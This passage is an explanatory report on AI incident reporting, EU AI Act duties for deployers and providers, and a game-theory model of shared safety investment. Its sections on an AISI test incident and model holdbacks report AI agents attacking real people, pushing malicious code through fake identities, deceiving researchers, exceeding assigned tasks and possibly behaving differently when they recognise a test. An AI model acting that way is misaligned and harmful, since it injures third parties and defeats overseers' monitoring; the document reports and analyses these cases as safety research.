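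Missing reports slow detection. If deployers report one case in five, the pool receives two reports a month instead of ten, and the average wait for the third report rises from nine days to 45. The calculation also depends on the failure being equally likely at every deployer. A fault that appears only with medical calendars would be easier to spot in a pool of clinics than in one that mixes clinics with banks and game studios.

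The provider of a closed model already processes every customer's requests, but it may not be able to do the pooling alone. Its contracts may limit which conversations it can keep or read. Even with full access, it may see just a polite confirmation of a blood test. The conversation is an incident because the patient has no appointment, and only the clinic knows that.

### A report that loses its author $19,500

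Suppose a deployer spends $20,000 on staff time and legal advice to investigate a failure and write a full report, and the resulting repair saves 1,000 deployers $500 each.

- Value to all deployers: 1,000 × $500 = $500,000
- Net gain to the group: $500,000 − $20,000 = $480,000
- Net result for the author: $500 − $20,000 = −$19,500

The report is worth 25 times what it costs, but a deployer that considers only its own finances won't write it. A hospital chain with 41 clinics, each saving $500, would gain $20,500, so it would report out of self-interest. Smaller deployers could then benefit from the chain's reports, but only for faults the chain notices.

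The $500,000 value also depends on someone acting on the report. If the provider repairs only one reported fault in 25, a report's expected value to the whole group falls to $20,000, which equals its cost. Below that rate, full reports cost more than they are worth. A provider that ignores its customers' reports therefore leaves faults in place and also removes the reason to write more reports.

Later reports can also be worth less than the first. If the engineers need three cases to find the cause, another seven full reports would cost $140,000 and add little. A better arrangement might start with a short notice that takes the receptionist an hour, with the provider asking for a full investigation only when it needs one. The notice would cost the clinic $200 and the repair would save it $500, so the clinic would have a reason to send the notice even without a legal duty, provided the notice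 had a fair chance of helping to bring about the repair.

This sum leaves out the legal and reputational risks of reporting. A report may give an injured patient evidence for a lawsuit, or a journalist a story. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect detailed data on their own systems, but that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures of test incidents rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability. A company that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided those questions, at least for a while.

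### Open databases and members' clubs

A published incident record is a public good. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are open to everyone, so a clinic can read every entry without contributing one.

They also contain little of the detail an engineer needs. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, both draw on news articles, and such databases mostly record high-level information that is useful for spotting trends. One entry in the monitor, OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), describes how people got into a restricted model through an outside contractor. The entry would alert deployers to the risk from contractors' logins, but its summary is AI-generated from press coverage, and a deployer would need to know which check failed to look for the same gap.

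Incident data becomes a club good when companies share it only within a membership group. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI providers, announced an agreement for its members to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Hospitals have long shared warnings about cyberattacks through Health-ISAC, a membership body. Secrecy can be useful because a detailed account of how someone defeated a safeguard also helps the next attacker until the provider repairs the safeguard.

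A club can also discourage free riding by threatening to expel members that don't report incidents. Suppose members write 60 reports a year, each worth $500 to every member. Membership is then worth $30,000 a year, so a clinic would rather spend $20,000 on one report than lose access to the other members'. With fewer than 40 reports a year, the threat wouldn't be enough. A more basic problem is that other members can't tell whether a clinic that reports nothing had no incidents or kept quiet about them, and a clinic that never reads its logs can truthfully say it found nothing.

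The clinic may not be able to join a closed exchange between providers. Providers can tell each other about a fault there while thousands of deployers continue to use the affected model, so the exchange helps deployers only if it leads to a repair or a public warning.

### Who has to report by law

The reporting duties already in force fall on providers. Only one of the duties below covers ordinary deployers, and it does not apply until December 2027.

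| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Immediately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start later |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | 2 days for some of the gravest incidents | 2 August 2025 |
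| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

A high-risk system is one whose use could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that scores exams or sorts job applications. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty under Article 73. In its draft guidance of September 2025, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

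Article 26 also covers risks that have not yet caused an incident. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. Suspension could cost far more than a report, so deployers have a reason not to look closely for risks. The Act counters this by requiring them to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

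Article 73 gives the provider at most 15 days to report an incident. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, that period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a clinic that waits a week may use up half of the provider's time. Reporting is partly for collective benefit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, which is also the reason for pooling reports.

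An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 formally applies already, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so it has little practical effect yet. Even after the new dates, many older systems will be exempt. Under the transitional provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

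Both American laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable models. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The clinic, which only uses a model, has no reporting duty under either law.

The severity threshold also limits what gets reported. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists what makes an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A missed blood test would not normally qualify, even if the same fault would eventually cause a death elsewhere. Yet reports of minor failures could give warning before anyone is hurt.

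Providers of the largest general-purpose models get closer to this. Their incident reports should include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a provider can pass on only the near misses it knows about, and no law yet requires the clinic to report its own. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending Article 73 to every type of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. At $20,000 a report, that would be an expensive way to learn about missed blood tests, and a duty to send short notices would be easier to defend.

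### What protection from penalty did for aviation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines. Weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes details that would identify the reporter. The FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

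NASA has since received more than two million reports, which shows that many people will describe their own mistakes when reporting is confidential and carries some protection. We can't tell from the total how many crashes the reports prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites aviation's limited immunity as an example of how to encourage voluntary reporting.

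A deployer today is in a similar position to a pilot in 1975, because the provider that receives its report can also suspend its account for breaking the usage policy. If the clinic's fault report would reveal that staff had been using the assistant for something the policy forbids, the manager might prefer not to send it. A neutral collector could remove that fear. It would do less about lawsuits from patients, which probably worry a clinic more and which neither a provider nor a regulator can waive.

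### An incident made public

After one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected the problem and warned the public. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, run 122 times across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' cyber safeguards. It found that in ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

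The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They found several contributing causes, including the open internet access and faulty instructions that made some tasks look impossible within the rules. The instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery.

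AISI bore much of the burden. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing only around the start of October. It had also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Others shared the benefits. AISI explained its new controls in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) so that people doing similar work could use them. It also turned the incident into a test for another company's model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulations run before the model's release, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

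AISI is a government body meant to find and explain such risks, and it has no customers to lose, so its openness is weak evidence that a bank or clinic would be as open. It is better evidence of what a detailed public report can achieve once somebody pays for it.

On 23 October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026) each published a further analysis. AISI's researchers replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other providers' models, so the findings are relevant to more than Anthropic's customers. They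 also cautioned that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A deployer that checks an agent by reading its stated reasons might accept an invalid one.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found newer models attacked much less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If training explains the improvement, a deployer that upgrades should see it in its own product. If the models were only reacting to the test, the improvement may not carry over, and the deployer would have to find that out from its own logs.

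## Why do providers and deployers leave safety to each other?

A deployer that tests its own product catches some of the faults its provider missed. If the law requires deployers to test, the provider can count on this and may test less itself, so a rule intended to improve the safety of AI products could reduce it.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari used game theory, which studies what people or companies do when each one's best choice depends on what the others do, to work out when providers and deployers would leave safety to each other. Their paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to restaurants and their suppliers. If restaurants have to inspect every ingredient and their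 suppliers have no such duty, the suppliers may relax their own quality controls.

### A game with one provider and one deployer

The game has one provider and one deployer, which adapts the provider's model for one field and sells the result. The product has two qualities, performance (α) and safety (β). Each is a single number that starts at zero. The companies move in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces minimum levels of safety, called floors. The provider's floor, θG, applies to the model it hands over. The deployer's floor, θD, applies to the finished product.
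2. The provider raises performance to α₀ and safety to β₀, or stays out.
3. The deployer raises them further, to α₁ and β₁, or stays out. It cannot lower either one.
4. The product earns revenue. The provider gets a share δ and the deployer gets the rest.

If either company stays out, both earn nothing. Each wants to earn as much as it can, and the provider can predict how the deployer will respond.

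Costs are quadratic, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. In the simplest case that Laufer and colleagues work through, each unit of performance or safety brings in one unit of revenue, an improvement costs its own square, and the companies split the revenue equally (δ = 0.5). The case is "separable", meaning that work on safety makes work on performance neither cheaper nor dearer. Each company's earnings are its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

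provider's earnings = 0.5 × (α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

deployer's earnings = 0.5 × (α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose there are no floors. A company that adds safety pays the whole cost but keeps only half of the revenue it brings in. Once the company has added an amount x, further safety costs 2x per unit, so the company stops when 2x reaches 0.5, at x = 0.25. The same reasoning applies to performance. Each company therefore adds 0.25 of each, and the finished product has 0.5 of each. Revenue is 1, and each company receives 0.5, spends 0.0625 on safety and 0.0625 on performance, and makes a profit of 0.375.

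The provider and the deployer each stop working on safety too early because half of the revenue from that work goes to the other company. If they could agree to do more, both would earn more.

### How a floor can lower safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 it would have reached anyway. The deployer must then reach 0.45 even if the provider hands over a model with no safety at all.

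If the provider adds no safety, the deployer adds the whole 0.45. Revenue falls to 0.95, so each company receives 0.475. The provider spends 0.0625 on performance and earns 0.4125. The deployer spends 0.0625 on performance and 0.2025 on safety, and earns 0.21. Compared with the old arrangement, the provider loses 0.025 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The deployer would prefer the old arrangement, but it still does better than if it stayed out and earned nothing.

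Laufer and colleagues say a rule backfires when it leaves the product less safe than no rule would. In this case, the floors that backfire are easy to find. Performance can be ignored because it adds the same amount to the provider's earnings either way.

- If the provider adds 0.25 of safety, its net gain from safety is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.
- If it adds none, its net gain is 0.5 × θD, because the deployer has to bring safety up to the floor.

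The provider does better by adding no safety when 0.5 × θD is more than 0.1875, which happens when the floor, θD, is above 0.375. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. If the floor is 0.5 or higher, the finished product's safety cannot fall below 0.5, because the deployer has to meet the floor. The rule therefore backfires when θD is between 0.375 and 0.5. The loss is largest just above 0.375, where the product has about a quarter less safety than it would with no rule.

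A floor slightly above 0.5 raises safety, but the provider still contributes nothing to it. At a floor of 0.6, the provider earns 0.4875 and the deployer 0.1275. At 0.75, the deployer earns nothing, so with any higher floor the provider has to contribute to keep the deployer in the market.

| Floors | Safety added by provider | Safety added by deployer | Final safety | Provider earns | Deployer earns |
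|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Deployer 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.4125 | 0.21 |
| Deployer 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| Provider 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| Provider 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

A minimum safety requirement for the provider alone doesn't backfire. The deployer moves second and cannot remove the safety it receives, so it still adds its usual 0.25.

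Theorem 6.1 of the paper shows that some floor on the deployer alone backfires in a whole class of games with quadratic costs. These are the games where safety work and performance work raise each other's costs little enough that, without rules, both companies would invest in both. With the costs and revenues used here, the term for this interaction must be below 1, and in the separable case it is 0. A floor just below the level of safety the product would have reached anyway backfires because the provider loses almost no revenue but can save some or all of what it spends on safety. The theorem as printed places the floor just below the provider's own contribution, which in the worked case would be just under 0.25 and would change nothing. The argument in the proof's introduction requires a floor just below the safety of the finished product.

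The companies cannot always solve the problem by splitting the revenue differently. Laufer and colleagues let them bargain over the split, δ, once they knew the rule. They tried three ways of choosing δ, which maximised the sum of the two companies' earnings, the product of those earnings, or the smaller of the two. Across 49,686 simulated games, some combination of floors still backfired under each method.

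### Why a promise isn't enough

The last row of the table shows the best outcome for the two companies together. With a floor of 0.5 on the provider and 1 on the deployer, each adds 0.5 of safety, twice what it would choose alone. Revenue rises to 1.5, and each company earns 0.4375 instead of 0.375.

Suppose there are no floors, and the two companies each promise to add 0.5 of safety. The provider goes first and keeps its promise. The deployer can then keep its promise and earn 0.4375, or add only 0.25 and earn 0.5. It adds 0.25, which leaves the provider with 0.3125, less than if nobody had promised anything. The provider can foresee this, so it adds only 0.25, and the outcome is the same as if there had been no promises.

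Enforced safety minimums prevent the deployer from doing less, which makes it safe for the provider to do more. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it binds the companies to something they both want but cannot trust each other to do. They point out that both companies would be willing to pay for it. In the worked case, their combined earnings rise from 0.75 to 0.875, so enforcement would be worth up to 0.125 to them.

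Both floors are needed. With a floor of 1 on the deployer alone, the product would still reach a safety of 1, but the provider would contribute only about 0.16 of that, just enough to keep the deployer from leaving, and the deployer would earn nothing.

The paper notes that the floors can also be seen as contracts that are more demanding than a plain split of the revenue. A provider and a deployer could write minimum safety levels into their agreement without a regulator, provided that each could check the other's work and had a remedy if it fell short.

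A second theorem shows that, in a wide range of games with quadratic costs, safety floors slightly above what each company would have chosen on its own make the product safer and both companies richer. The exceptions include games where work on safety already makes performance much cheaper to improve, or work on performance does the same for safety. Companies in those games may already have enough reason to invest in both.

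### What the result depends on

Changing the worked case one assumption at a time shows which of them the result needs.

In the game, the two companies' safety work is added together, so the deployer can replace whatever the provider leaves out. Some real safety work can be replaced this way. If the provider doesn't screen answers for bad medical advice, the clinic can buy a filter that does. But no such substitute exists for the provider's refusal training or the clinic's identity check.

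If safety instead equals the smaller of the two contributions (a weakest-link good), each company still adds 0.25 without rules, and the product's safety is 0.25. The deployer could not make up the difference if the provider added less, so a floor on the deployer gives the provider no reason to cut back. A floor of 0.45 on the deployer's contribution would leave safety at 0.25 and waste the deployer's extra work. A floor on the deployer therefore risks backfiring mainly where one company's work can replace the other's, as with filters and some kinds of testing.

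How much customers pay for safety also matters. In the worked case, they value it as highly as performance. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would add any without a rule, and no floor could make things worse. If a unit of safety brought in 0.2 instead of 1, the product's safety would reach only 0.1 without a rule, and only floors between 0.075 and 0.1 would make things worse. Misuse resistance is closer to the low-payment cases, since it mostly protects people who are not customers. A weak rule for deployers is less likely to do harm there, because the provider has less voluntary safety work to withdraw.

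The game also assumes that a deployer always meets its floor. Suppose that 60% of deployers comply with the floor of 0.45, the others add only the 0.25 that suits them, and the provider cannot tell in advance which kind it is selling to. The provider would then do best by adding 0.1. Products from compliant deployers would reach 0.45 and the others only 0.35, for an average of 0.41, which is worse than with full compliance. If fewer than 40% of deployers complied, the provider could not rely on them and would go back to adding 0.25, bringing every product up to 0.5. A weak rule would therefore do the most damage if many deployers followed it and many others ignored it.

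Fine-tuning can violate the assumption that a deployer never lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that training a model further for performance can weaken its safeguards, especially when the weights are open. Suppose such training destroys half of the safety the provider built in. The provider then gets half as much revenue from each unit it adds, so it adds 0.125, of which 0.0625 survives. Without a rule, the product reaches about 0.31 instead of 0.5, including the deployer's 0.25. The range of floors that backfire shrinks to between 0.28 and 0.31, but only because the provider already adds less without a rule.

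Most providers have more than one deployer. The game allows for this, though the paper's theorems cover only one. With two identical deployers and no rules, the provider would receive half of the revenue from both, so it would add 0.5 of safety, and each product would reach 0.75. Now suppose that one deployer, a hospital, has to meet a floor of 0.7, and the other, a law firm, has no floor. The provider would cut its contribution to 0.25. The hospital's product would fall to 0.7, and the law firm's would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. A weak rule for one industry could therefore reduce safety most in another industry that the rule doesn't cover. A provider with thousands of deployers would have less reason to make this cut if only a few of them had to meet a floor, because it would lose revenue on all the others.

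Laufer and colleagues don't model several providers competing for the same deployers. A provider that cut its safety work might lose customers to one that didn't, particularly if those customers had to meet a legal safety minimum and wanted to do so cheaply. That would work against backfiring, but only if deployers could tell which models were safer before they bought.

Earlier theory doesn't settle the matter either. Laufer and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore in which product liability does not necessarily hold back innovation. But that model has only one company, so no company in it could leave safety to another.

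The backfiring effect is a theoretical prediction, and Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East that the game does not measure any existing law. The paper uses theory partly because each kind of regulation is difficult to test in practice. A direct test would compare providers' safety work before and after a rule for deployers took effect, and would have to separate the rule's influence from other changes over the same period. Until someone does that, the game is better evidence that a rule for deployers could backfire than that any particular rule does.

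### Two providers that held models back

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models because of safety problems. These decisions are consistent with the game, in which an unregulated provider still does half of the safety work. They are more useful as evidence on whether providers ever do more safety work than their own earnings justify.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is to last until the classifiers improve. It has delayed some launches, and Amodei called such delays costly.

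Anthropic did this work itself, though it could have tried to leave it to its customers by telling deployers to install their own filters. A company has little commercial reason to do such work, because much of the benefit goes to outsiders.

It is less clear how much the pause cost Anthropic, which could keep selling the models it had already released. On the same day, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next generation, which does not affect the current range, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security. Yet its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is weak evidence about the release pause itself, because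 investors were reacting to several announcements at once, but it suggests that they did not expect the announcements together to hurt the company much.

The pause also delayed deployers. A software firm that had planned a product around the next Claude model had to wait, even if its own use carried no risk of misuse.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company known for responsible practices attracts staff and sometimes customers, so its rivals copy the practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. In the game, a good reputation increases a provider's benefit from safety, so the provider adds more of it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of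 its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026) is more sceptical in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepting that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but adding that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice. Outside pressure is part of the background. In June 2026, as Laufer recounts in Fast Company Middle East, the US government required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A provider that has been through this may tighten its safeguards partly to avoid a repeat.

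OpenAI's decision is easier to explain by self-interest. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed in September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

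These faults would have harmed a deployer directly. If the clinic's assistant opened records it had no reason to open and then lied about it, the clinic would look for another supplier. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting than a company with nothing else to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month. The case shows that a provider will sometimes drop a nearly finished product instead of leaving customers to manage its faults, but not that it would do the same if the harm fell on outsiders or if it had no other new model on the market.

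Both cases also come from a biased sample, because companies have reason to announce that they held back a model for safety and to keep quiet about releasing one despite doubts. Neither decision followed a new rule for deployers, so they can't show whether such a rule would lead a provider to do less about safety.

Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. Amodei also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. This too is a rule used as a commitment device, but it would bind rival providers, whereas the floors in the game bind a provider and its deployer.

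The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would also apply to companies that build frontier models. It includes risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on how fast companies may use AI to build more capable AI. In the game, this resembles a floor on the provider alone. Setting that floor at 0.5 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.75. The provider then earns 0.0625 less, while the deployer earns 0.125 more without doing any extra work.

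## What does the law require of deployers?

The EU's AI Act sets minimum legal requirements for both providers and deployers. Most of the deployers' obligations apply only to sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, where a bad decision hurts the person being assessed. The Act has far fewer rules for a deployer whose carelessness helps a criminal or weakens a safeguard that strangers rely on.

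### Provider, deployer or both

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as it now stands. The Act distinguishes a model from a system built with it, such as a booking assistant. A company that supplies a model or a system under its own name is a provider, and a company that builds its system on a general-purpose model is a "downstream provider". A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

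Suppose the clinic is in Dublin. It is probably the assistant's downstream provider as well as its deployer, because it wrote its own standing instructions, connected the model to its calendar and offers the result under its own name, and the Act also covers systems that an organisation builds for its own use. If the clinic had bought a finished booking assistant from a software firm, the firm would be the downstream provider and the clinic only a deployer.

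Either role carries few duties unless the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use appears in the Act's Annex III. That list includes sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients. Booking appointments isn't on it, so the clinic's assistant is probably not high-risk.

Several dates changed in July 2026 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The current ones are as follows.

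| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5 | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Avoid banned practices | 2 February 2025; newest bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Article 50 | Providers and some deployers | Disclose the use of AI | 2 August 2026; later for some marking duties |
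| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Inform companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 25 to 27 | Companies that supply or use Annex III systems | Use, assess and modify them responsibly | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26 | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems in regulated products | Use and modify them responsibly | 2 August 2028 |

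### Duties that apply now

Since February 2025, Article 4 has required every deployer to take measures on its staff's "AI literacy". These originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. In July 2026 the European Union reduced the requirement to measures that support literacy, and added that nobody has to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge. The clinic might comply by showing its receptionist how the assistant tends to go wrong. An hour of such training would also make useful fault reports more likely, though a deployer could comply without mentioning reports.

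Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its best-known rule requires a system's provider to design the product so that people know they are talking to a machine. The Dublin clinic is the provider of its assistant, so it has to add the notice itself, whereas a clinic that bought a finished assistant could expect the software firm to have done so. No notice is needed when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are talking to a machine.

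Deployers have disclosure duties of their own. If the clinic generates a realistic video of its best-known doctor explaining a vaccine, it has to disclose that the video is artificial. If it publishes an AI-written article about a local measles outbreak, it has to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A deployer that uses AI to read people's emotions, or to categorise them by their biometric data, generally has to tell them.

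The July amendment made one exception to the August date, giving providers with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic text, images, sound and video in a form that other software can detect. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, notes that the extension does not cover the other transparency duties. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has issued guidelines to help companies comply, and that there is also a voluntary code on marking.

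Article 5 bans nine practices by the European Commission's count, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

This ban directly targets misuse, and it restricts providers much more than deployers. A provider may not supply a system that foreseeably produces such material unless the system has reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose, which includes getting round a lawful system's safeguards. According to Recital 12 of the amending regulation, a deployer may keep using a poorly protected system for lawful work, and producing a banned image by accident does not break the rule. A company that builds a public image-editing app on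 someone else's model is the app's provider, so it can't rely on this and needs safeguards of its own.

### High-risk uses from December 2027

Suppose the clinic also buys software that ranks applicants for a nursing job. This use is on the Annex III list, so from 2 December 2027 Article 26 will require the clinic to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
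- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, keep its logs and report risks and serious incidents;
- tell applicants that it is using the system.

The duty to follow instructions gives the provider's manual legal force. If the provider warns in the manual that the software misjudges foreign nursing qualifications and tells customers to have a person read those applications, the practice manager has to read them. A provider can therefore write part of the shared safety plan and have a regulator enforce the deployer's side. It can also use the manual to hand customers work that it could have done more cheaply itself.

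Article 26 also requires the person overseeing the system to have the authority to do so, which a receptionist lacks if she sees the rankings but isn't allowed to overrule them. The clinic is otherwise free to organise its staff as it chooses. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system can usually ask the deployer to explain what part the system played.

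A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a small firm the lower figure is the maximum, so a clinic with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

Some deployers will be exempt from Article 26 well after 2027. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption for older systems depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If the software firm sold its first copy in 2026 and never significantly changed the design, a clinic that bought a copy in 2029 would apparently owe none of these duties. A clinic using an identical tool from a firm that entered the market later could face different rules that same year.

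Article 27 also requires a smaller group of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The group consists of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use Annex III systems to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A private clinic that treats patients for the public health service would probably have to do this assessment before first using the hiring software, but a law firm using the same software would not.

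The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often. It also covers which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or rely on the provider's. Since July, it can also refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator.

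Public authorities must also register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment. Most of the database is public, so a hospital elsewhere could learn of a risk it had missed. A private clinic's assessment helps other deployers only if the regulator acts on it.

### When a deployer takes on the provider's duties

Article 25 makes a deployer the legal provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

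- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by changing it in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Repurposing is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a clinic buys a booking assistant, and its manager later adds an instruction to rank emergency patients by urgency. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. Once the high-risk rules apply, that instruction could make the clinic a provider, responsible for the risk management, technical documentation and formal assessment that the Act requires of software manufacturers.

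The original provider must then help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The July amendment set out this list and added that a breach of the duty can lead to a fine. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious software firm has good reason to put that in its standard terms. The clinic would then have a manufacturer's obligations without knowing the system as well as its manufacturer does, so it has a strong reason to get the firm's agreement before changing what the assistant is for.

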